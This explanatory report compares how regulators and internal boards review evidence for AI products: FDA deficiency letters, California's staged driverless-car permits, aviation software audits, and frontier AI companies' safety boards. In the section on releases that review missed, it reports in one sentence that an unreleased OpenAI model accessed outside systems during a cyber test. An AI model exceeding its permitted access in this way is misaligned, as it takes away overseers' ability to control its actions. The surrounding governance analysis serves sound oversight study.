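EU figures are harder to interpret. The European Commission surveys notified bodies about applications, certificates and refusals under the medical device law, but a body may refuse an application only because it isn't authorised to assess that type of product. The manufacturer then applies to another body, and the refusal is unrelated to the quality of its evidence. Notified bodies also work through rounds of questions, often with a limit on how many, and a manufacturer that is doing badly can withdraw before the body decides. Refusal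 counts leave out these withdrawals, as does the FDA's count of refused 510(k)s.

EU device law requires manufacturers to tell a new notified body about any earlier application that another body refused or that they withdrew before a decision. The first body must also inform the others of a withdrawal. These rules are meant to stop manufacturers from hiding a bad result by changing certifiers. The new body can ask what went wrong, which a hospital or patient cannot easily do.

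The AI Act will give notified bodies stronger powers to investigate deficiencies. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, describe these powers for safety components in machinery, such as a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes too close. The notified body can examine the datasets, demand further evidence or tests, and in some circumstances access the model. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system and apply again. This is much harsher than a request for a better test, because the old test results no longer apply to the retrained model.

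### Why submissions fall short

The FDA doesn't publish its deficiency letters or a tally of what they contain, so the evidence on causes is indirect. The best evidence is still the agency's reply to Harrison.ai, in which it attributed every hold at least partly to performance testing but didn't say what was wrong with the tests.

Submissions commonly fail because the developer tested something other than the product's intended use. The stroke company can easily check for this by comparing each phrase of its intended use with its results. Developers of other systems first have to turn a vague purpose into something measurable, which Locherer and colleagues regard as a great challenge. Their example is a system that detects people, where five missed detections in successive frames would be a useful warning sign.

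A developer might instead report that the system finds a person in 90% of frames. If each miss is independent and the camera takes 30 frames a second, five misses in a row will occur about once for every hour that a person is in view. But misses tend to cluster. The system may miss someone crouching behind a pallet for several seconds, so a robot with the same 90% detection rate can be far more dangerous. A reviewer would be right to call the submission deficient, because the reported figure, though accurate, doesn't show whether the robot will stop in time.

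Companies submit unrepresentative data partly because they are easier to collect. A company can get thousands of scans from one hospital in a few weeks, while each additional hospital requires another contract and another privacy review. Data collection also limits subgroup results. If a hospital's archive doesn't record patients' ethnicity, the company can't report results by ethnicity. If a deficiency letter asks for those results, the company would have to go back to the hospital for the missing information or recruit new patients.

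Sometimes the standard changes, or does not exist when the company designs its study. Congress tightened the rules on device cybersecurity at the end of 2022. Companies about to file had to catch up, and the FDA had to give extra training in fiscal 2023 to the staff who audit its letters. A company can add cybersecurity documents late, but it can't change where its patients came from if it recruited them in 2024, before the FDA published its draft guidance on AI devices.

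Locherer and colleagues find that certifiers have yet to accept any concrete, systematic method for assessing AI safety components, although they have such methods for ordinary software. The EU's new machinery law applies from January 20, 2027. If a manufacturer files in the first months using a sensible method, the notified body could still ask for a different one.

One proposed remedy is a safety case that an assessor can check claim by claim, with each safety requirement expressed as a measurable property of the model. This would help the assessor find a weak claim quickly. It is less likely to reveal a fault that is visible only when two claims are compared, such as when the same hospital appears in one part of the file as a training hospital and in another as a test hospital.

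### The temptation to file early

A company may also file a submission that it knows is incomplete in substance and let the reviewers find the gaps, which can be a rational choice. In fiscal 2025, companies that asked for advice through a Pre-Submission waited an average of 62 days for written feedback, and FDA staff would not assess finished data. Companies that filed a 510(k) got their first substantive response after an average of 52 days, from specialists who had read the whole file. Because about two in three submissions get a deficiency letter anyway, an applicant may see little point in working on the evidence for another three months before filing.

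The tactic is bad for everyone else because reviewers spend time finding faults that the company could have found itself. The company also risks having to file and pay again, since the FDA will delete the submission if the missing study takes longer than 180 days.

Some of the figures fit this explanation. The FDA deleted one in six of the De Novo requests it accepted in fiscal 2024. At least two in five of that year's De Novo applicants used 177 days or more of their own time, close to the limit for a single reply, according to the FDA. Companies that only needed to clarify a paragraph would have answered much sooner. But the same pattern would appear if companies had filed in good faith and then found they needed a new study. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the companies believed when they filed.

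A higher fee for a second cycle would discourage deliberate early filing, but it would also burden companies that had misunderstood a vague standard, especially small ones. Faster answers to simple questions before filing, which the FDA has proposed for fiscal 2028, would weaken the incentive to file early without burdening those companies.

### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

Researchers can't read failed submissions, so they have studied the public summaries of authorised devices. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 AI devices, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices and found that 95.5%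 lacked patient demographics and 47% did not give the study design.

A short public summary may omit results that the FDA saw, so these studies probably overstate how often the evidence itself was missing. The 510(k) route also does not always require clinical data. But hospitals have only the public record, and for most of these devices they cannot tell from it whether the product works for their own patients.

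The FDA's draft guidance now asks for subgroup results, but a new applicant may assume that it needs none if the predicate's maker published none. A company that copies the evidence behind a 2019 clearance could therefore receive a deficiency letter for a study that would once have passed.

Branden Lee and colleagues studied 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices without reported clinical validation. Early recalls would be expected if testing before sale had missed faults that users soon noticed.

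The link between recalls and a lack of published validation is suggestive but not strong. So many authorised devices lack published validation that a large share of recalls would involve them by chance. The 60 recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so a few products with many recalls could account for much of the pattern. Widely used products also give people more opportunities to notice a fault, and publicly traded companies, which have the most customers, accounted for the great majority of recalls. A fairer test would compare validated and unvalidated devices of the same type and age, with similar numbers of users. A recall can also be a minor software correction, while a device that misses strokes in one group of patients may never be recalled.

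### When reviewers ask for too much

Companies have long complained that some deficiencies reflect a reviewer's curiosity more than a real doubt about the product. Since 1997 American law has required the FDA to take the "least burdensome" approach, asking only for what it needs to reach a decision. In January 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the FDA applies this rule to its requests. Medtech Insight's *Least Burdensome Additional-Info Requests?* reports that the GAO concluded the FDA needed formal measures of its performance. The FDA defended its record but planned more assessments.

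The GAO said that the FDA could not show how well it was following the rule, but did not find that reviewers had broken it, so its finding is narrower than the complaint.

The FDA's audits of its deficiency letters make it somewhat harder for reviewers to ask unnecessary questions, because reviewers have to explain how each problem affects the decision. But the auditors check whether a letter gives a reason, not whether the reason is good, so a letter could pass the audit while requesting a study that nobody needs. For fiscal 2026 the FDA also scheduled an audit of its "least burdensome flag", which companies can use to challenge a request. An outside assessor was due to examine how the agency handles deficiencies in the same year.

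Requests for more evidence are harder to judge when the reviewer has learned something since the predicate reached the market. Suppose the FDA cleared the predicate on old scans and now asks the stroke company to follow new patients for three months. The company can fairly say that its competitor never had to do this, and that the law requires only that the two products be equivalent. But the reviewer may know that hospitals have since reported missed strokes with products of this type. It is then reasonable to request evidence on that problem, though a three-month study may be a more expensive way to get it than a targeted test on the kinds of stroke that the earlier products missed.

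The FDA could measure how often reviewers ask for more than they need by having specialists from another office read a sample of letters and judge whether each request was necessary to reach a decision. It could also publish how often it drops a request after a company objects. In the meantime, a company that considers a request excessive does best to contest only that request and offer a cheaper test that would resolve the same doubt.

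## Granting permission in stages

The stroke company can find its 108 stroke cases before it sells anything, but deadly crashes are too rare for a maker of driverless cars to collect equivalent evidence before launch. Regulators therefore use staged review, in which they allow a small deployment, look at the results, and then decide whether to allow a larger one.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

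About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 250 million miles (3 / 1.2 × 100 million) without a death to establish with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to cover that distance.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death. A longer test can allow for some deaths, but that car would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers.

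Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. At the death rate for human drivers, about 3.2 people would have died over that distance. At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, among them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him.

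With two deaths in 270 million miles, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million, almost twice the national human rate. Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but leaving them out would be unfair because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The human rate is also a rough benchmark. It counts each death once even if two cars were involved, which makes it too strict for a company that counts every crash its cars are in. But it also includes fast rural roads, where Waymo does little driving, which makes it too lenient.

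Injury crashes are far more common, so they show much sooner whether a car is safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had found 82% fewer of them than comparable human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles. If human drivers in those cities have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, against about 194 for Waymo. Chance variation in a count of 194 is only about 14% either way. At those rates, a test of two million miles would have a 94% chance of showing that the car was better than human drivers.

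This is strong evidence about injuries, although Waymo did the analysis itself and people often fail to report minor crashes. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still handle some rare, deadly situation badly.

### California's four permissions

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, and some provisions took effect later. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV handles the permit for each of these three stages. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), whose requirements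 the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

| Permission | Main evidence the company needs first | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads; qualified, trained drivers; a description of the safety case | Use public roads with someone ready to take over |
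| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles with a safety driver; records of crashes, hard braking and system failures; plans for remote support and emergencies | Use public roads with nobody in the driver's seat |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver; similar records, including cars that got stuck in traffic; an up-to-date description of the safety case | Operate outside the testing programme |
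| Paid passenger service | A DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan | Charge fares |

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) confirms that the second 50,000 miles are in addition to the first. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Members of the public may ride during testing, but only for free.

Driving 50,000 miles provides almost no evidence about a car's death rate. By the rule of three, a car that causes no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate 5,000 times that of human drivers. The requirement does help to expose common faults, since one that occurs every 5,000 miles should appear about ten times. It also limits the harm. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would kill 0.006 people on average over 50,000 miles, but 32 over 270 million.

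A weakness of testing with a safety driver is that the driver takes over before many mistakes become crashes. To learn what the car would have done by itself, the company has to reconstruct the scene in simulation, and the answer depends on how well the simulation models other road users.

**The safety case.** Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, the testing rules, a company must describe its safety case even for the first permit. It has to argue that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The evidence must cover five areas:

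- *functional safety*, such as what happens when a sensor breaks;
- *safety of the intended function*, which concerns cars that work as designed but misjudge a situation;
- the safety of the AI;
- cybersecurity;
- daily operations.

The company also describes how its tests cover dangerous situations, including ones it has not yet identified. If staff assist the cars remotely, it gives the average and maximum delay on the connection and explains how it tested that the system works despite this delay. The DMV may bring in outside experts. But the company has to submit only a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, and it can leave out proprietary parts of the system design. A reviewer who suspects a weak step may therefore have to ask for more.

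When a company applies for permission to deploy, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* gives officials 30 business days to tell it whether anything is missing from the application, and another 30 to issue a notice of correction, the equivalent of a deficiency letter. The application expires after a year. The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the company's testing satisfies officials that the risk is not unreasonable, a standard with no numerical threshold.

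A deployment permit covers particular places, road types, speeds, vehicle models and hours. A company that wants to add freeways must complete at least 25,000 more test miles and file an amended application with an updated safety case.

When a company wants to carry paying passengers, the CPUC reviews passenger safety during the ride and leaves the review of the driving to the DMV. The company submits a passenger safety plan explaining how riders will find the right car, reach a human during the trip and get help if someone outside threatens them. The plan must also work for disabled passengers.

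At the CPUC, the full commission votes on a company's first application, and staff can approve later changes. Waymo waited 241 days for its first approval, then 42 and 54 days for approval of its next two expansions, but 198 days for the expansion that the CPUC approved in August 2026. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that staff had asked for more detail on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions.

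San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. CPUC staff replied that safety on the road is the DMV's responsibility and that the protest raised policy questions outside this review. This division of responsibility keeps the two agencies from repeating each other's work, but it can leave an objector without a hearing. In this case, the DMV had approved the expansion two months before the CPUC received the protest.

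### Cruise and the missing part of a crash report

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, obtained California's first permit for paid driverless rides in 2022. TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive* lists the permit's limits: 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, from 10pm to 6am, at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. According to *Track 1A Decision*, a commissioner's draft ruling (Baker, 2026), the California Public Utilities Commission authorised wider services by both Cruise and Waymo on August 10, 2023. Cruise could now charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

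On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV said that Cruise did not show it footage of the dragging when they met the next day, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that investigated for the company later found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor connection, and had not pointed out the dragging. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, and the CPUC suspended its passenger permit. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business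 that December.

The crash and the concealment show different weaknesses in the earlier evidence. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, but people are so rarely trapped under cars that ordinary driving was unlikely to show how the software would respond. Cruise could have found the fault more quickly and safely by staging the situation with a dummy than by driving more miles.

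The concealment is more serious for staged review, because the regulator relies on the company's reports from one stage to decide on the next. If Cruise's account had stood, officials would have counted the crash as one that a human driver caused and the robotaxi handled by stopping. A company that is expanding quickly also has the most to lose from an honest report. Under the current rules, companies sign their reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately for misrepresenting safety information. A stronger safeguard would be to send officials the complete video and sensor record automatically after every injury, so that they would not have to rely on the company to point out the worst part.

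### Waymo and the closed freeway

On November 5, 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

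California's DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before officials can finish investigating. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no cars collided. It then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Its freeway rides in California had already been halted once that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

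Waymo's good injury record is consistent with the DMV's decision, because it is an average over mostly ordinary driving on city streets, while a freeway closure may put workers on foot in front of cars moving at 60 mph. Waymo obtained its freeway permission before the 2026 rules, but the 25,000 miles those rules now require for a new road type might not have revealed the problem either. If a car encounters an active closure every 5,000 miles, a company will see only five in that distance. A system that gets 45% of closures wrong would still have about a 5% chance of handling all five correctly.

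A better requirement would count encounters with closures as well as miles. Before allowing freeway driving, the DMV could ask for results from several hundred closures, most of them on a test track or in simulation, with layouts chosen by someone outside the company. The same evidence would help now. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The rules require the company to submit data on how it has done so, but don't specify how much data is enough.

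The ban also shows staged permission working. Because road type is a separate part of the permit, the DMV could withdraw permission for freeways within a week while Waymo kept carrying passengers on city streets. A regulator that can only allow or stop a whole service will probably wait longer to act.

### Auditing aircraft software before it flies

Aviation authorities don't wait for results from passengers. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, they or engineers acting for them typically audit a project at four points:

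1. *Planning.* The auditors check how the company intends to write and test the software, and whether the plan is strict enough for the harm a failure could cause.
2. *Development.* They pick samples and trace each requirement through the design to the code.
3. *Verification.* They check that the tests cover every requirement and that the company investigated failures.
4. *Completion.* They confirm that the finished version matches the one tested and review any problems still open.

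If the plan omits a necessary type of test, the company can add it in the first month instead of discovering the gap when the aircraft is ready for sale.

Two of these checks don't work for machine learning. Engineers can't trace a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog" to particular lines of code, because the behaviour comes from millions of numbers learned from data. Engineers also usually measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a single image can run almost all of a neural network's code, so full coverage shows very little about how thorough the tests were.

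The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has responded with "learning assurance", which it set out in guidance in 2024 and followed with a formal proposal in November 2025. The applicant specifies what data the model needs, shows that the data cover the intended flying conditions, controls the training, and tests whether the model can handle cases that were not in its training data. The applicant then tests the model again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware, where the results may differ. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that continue learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses.

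These audits would suit driverless cars too. An auditor at the planning stage could have asked how Waymo meant to test its cars' response to freeway closures before any car entered one. But auditors judge whether the company worked carefully, and careful work on a learned model can still leave faults that appear only in use. The audits can therefore supplement limited deployment but not replace it.

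### When every approval makes the next one harder to refuse

By the last stage, the company has spent most of its money and hired staff for the launch. Officials have also committed themselves, since a refusal may suggest that their earlier approvals were mistakes. Each deployment creates supporters too. The CPUC received 29 responses in favour of Waymo's 2026 expansion and two protests. Many of the favourable responses came from groups with a real stake, such as blind people who can't drive. They are legitimate evidence of benefit, but little evidence of whether the cars are ready for a new kind of road.

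Legal rules can narrow the choice further. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* reports that a court upheld Waymo's first passenger permit because the application met criteria the commission had already set. A commission that sets weak criteria will therefore find it hard to refuse an applicant that meets them.

This pressure can make the reviews much less effective. Suppose that each of four reviews has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous system. If the reviews are independent, only 6% of dangerous systems pass all four. But if the later reviewers rely on the earlier approvals, and their chances of catching the problem fall to 25%, 10% and 5%, 32% pass.

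An early approval can also remain in force after the design it covered has changed. After engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration had assessed a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing gave the function much more power to push the nose down. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the change. The function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

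Staging is still clearly better than a single decision for driverless cars, because the alternative is to approve a large fleet on inconclusive evidence or wait decades. Regulators can reduce the pressure to keep approving by publishing, before each stage begins, which results would justify the next stage and which would return the company to an earlier one. They can also give the final decision to someone who took no part in the earlier ones, and check at every stage whether the system has changed since the last approval.

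## Review by internal safety boards

At the companies that build the largest AI models, the people who review the evidence usually work for the person who wants to release the product. By contrast, California's DMV could take Waymo off the freeways within a week because it does not answer to Waymo. The AI companies' boards have similar names but quite different powers.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

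OpenAI's reviewers only advise the company's leaders. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release, some agents it uses only internally, and major changes to existing products. Staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive or a designated person then decides. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can make decisions without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

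Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. The policy has no rule for cases where the two disagree. They share their decision and the colleagues' feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of the directors and that its trustees may not directly hold company stock.

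Google publishes less about its procedure. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names the body that approves model releases as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Neither document lists the forum's members or explains who settles disputes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's governance section thin, which is fair because the section is only one paragraph long.

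Microsoft reviews far more products, so it sorts them first. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and an automatic system assigns the requirements the product must meet. A project goes to the Sensitive Uses team if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities, injure people, or restrict human rights. The first version of the company's frontier framework, from February 2025, gave executive officers or their delegates the final decision on the most advanced models. Microsoft says the framework's 2026 update did not change operational policy.

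| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who makes the final decision | Role of the board of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Can reverse a decision; its safety committee can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and other staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears of decisions promptly; must approve some Risk Reports |
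| Google DeepMind | Expert reviewers | The Launch Review forum | No published role in individual launches |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI and other specialists | Executive officers or delegates, for frontier models | A committee follows the programme as a whole |

Microsoft's sorting step has the same weakness as the FDA's scheme for AI in drug development, because the first assessment of risk depends on how the applicant describes its own product. A team in a hurry may describe an agent that sends emails by itself as a writing assistant. Microsoft asks factual questions, which makes this kind of misdescription harder than if teams rated their own risk. It has also added quality checks, but has not published how often those checks find mistakes.

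### What the reviewers see

OpenAI's group receives a Capabilities Report, which gives the model's test results for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. If the model has reached the "High" threshold in any of these areas, staff must also submit a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

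Google uses early-warning tests to see whether a model is near a "critical capability level". A model that has reached one needs a safety case before external release. Microsoft starts with general benchmarks of reasoning, autonomy and software engineering, then examines the stronger models more closely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) allows deployment only if the risk is low or medium after safeguards, and commits the company to pausing if it cannot get the risk that low.

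Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A new model does not need its own Risk Report, but if it is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. This avoids rewriting the same argument for every minor update, but much depends on what "significantly" means, which Anthropic itself decides.

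None of the four sets a numerical limit on the risk it will accept, so reviewers have to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a danger or whether a risk is "acceptable". This makes the details of the evidence very important. In the earlier cyberattack example, a board that reads only "5% success" will probably approve the release, but one that also learns that the testers had switched off the model's tools should send the report back. Microsoft requires a statement of how robust each evaluation is and any concerns about its validity, and OpenAI's Safeguards Report must include notable limitations, but company staff write both disclosures.

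A board may also hear that refusing a release would achieve little because a rival's model is just as dangerous. This argument can be correct for each company and still lead all of them to release something that none would have released first. Google may take other public models into account when it judges the risk of misuse. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report whenever this argument plays a major role. Anthropic's rule seems the best of the three because it takes the decision away from the executives who feel the competition most directly, although it depends on those executives admitting that the argument played a major role.

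### When outsiders look

OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but does not have to. At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to involve outsiders. In the year to June 2026, the company worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on the most severe ones. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from companies including Apollo Research. These outsiders mostly test the model. The team that examined DeepMind's safety case instead read the company's whole argument and assessed whether the conclusion followed.

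Anthropic has the most detailed rules for that second kind of review. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on similar companies for its income, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer sees the Risk Report with almost nothing removed and publishes its disagreements, including any about what Anthropic cut from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for such a review at any time (Anthropic, 2026).

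Otherwise the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that can replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Reports published nearly in full are presumably exempt because anyone can check them, but nobody has to, and few people will spend weeks doing so unpaid.

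A bigger problem is that the model may already be on sale by the time outside reviewers comment. Anthropic normally gives the report to the board and the trust after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. It sends the report to the outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and they then have 30 days to comment. They can still embarrass the company or influence its next decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

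### Releases that review changed, and some that it missed

The best-known failure involved the joint Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's account that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. It then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them later.

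The company has admitted that much, but other parts of the story rest on reporting. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, who published a book about Sam Altman in 2025, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and, by Hagey's account, found approval for only one. If the account is right, the directors had plenty of formal power but no routine way to learn that someone had skipped a step.

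The evidence on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is weaker. The Washington Post reported that staff squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew the results. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI said it had not cut corners. No public record shows whether longer testing would have changed the decision.

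Anthropic has disclosed some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The change may well have been sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can always extend a deadline it has missed, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it is fixing a flawed rule or weakening its commitment.

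Microsoft's case studies describe smaller changes that did result from review. While testing its image generator MAI-Image-1, staff found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. They made the filters stricter, accepting that this would also block some harmless pictures. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a Sensitive Uses review and then spent about three months in limited release before its general launch in June 2026. These are Microsoft's own examples, and both products went ahead.

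In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. Under the Preparedness Framework, Critical models need safeguards even during development. Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and was writing another version of the framework. An unreleased model had also accessed outside systems during a cyber test. The incident may have contributed to the pause as much as the threshold did. OpenAI later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra.

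On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The November pause is well documented and was a commercial sacrifice. It shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back a product, but not that a reviewer could have made them do so. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite turned many of the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. A later revision made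 clear that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit.

### Federal agencies

Boards in other organisations face a different temptation, because most of them review systems that their organisation wants to use, not sell.

The US Office of Management and Budget set the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and give people a way to challenge a decision. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and are supposed to stop using high-impact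 systems that don't comply.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publishes a summary.

This is a better record than any of the four companies publishes, because outsiders can see that the agency made an exception and why. But the independence is weaker than it looks, because the same memorandum makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency. One person therefore has to encourage adoption and decide when a safeguard impedes it. An officer can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact.

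### Hospital committees

A hospital can refuse a product without losing any sales. It also has data on its own patients, which the developer lacks. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis warning system on their own hospital's records, they found it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. They published these results in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the system.

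Many US hospitals use predictive models without checking them locally. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a national survey and reported in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals get less protection against the same product's faults.

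Duke University's health system has a thorough review process. Its committee takes each model through development, a silent trial in which staff do not see the output, a limited trial in real care, and general use, with a checkpoint between stages. By 2022 the committee was overseeing 52 models. The silent trial would be especially useful for the stroke company's software, because the hospital could count the strokes the software missed before any doctor relied on it.

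Few hospitals publish what happens to the proposals they review, but a Stanford Health Care team reported in 2024 that it had assessed six AI systems, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four had not necessarily failed the assessment, since hospitals also drop projects for lack of money or interest.

### Stanford's condition for research money

Stanford ran the best-documented internal review of AI projects, though it dealt with research proposals, not finished products. The university's existing ethics board considered risks to the people taking part in a study but not to society. In 2020 Michael Bernstein and colleagues set up an Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap, and the university's AI institute agreed not to release grant money until a project had completed the review.

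Applicants wrote a short statement describing how their research might harm society or groups within it, and what they would do about those harms. Faculty members from several fields read the statement. If they were not satisfied, they sent comments and the applicants revised the plan, more than once if necessary.

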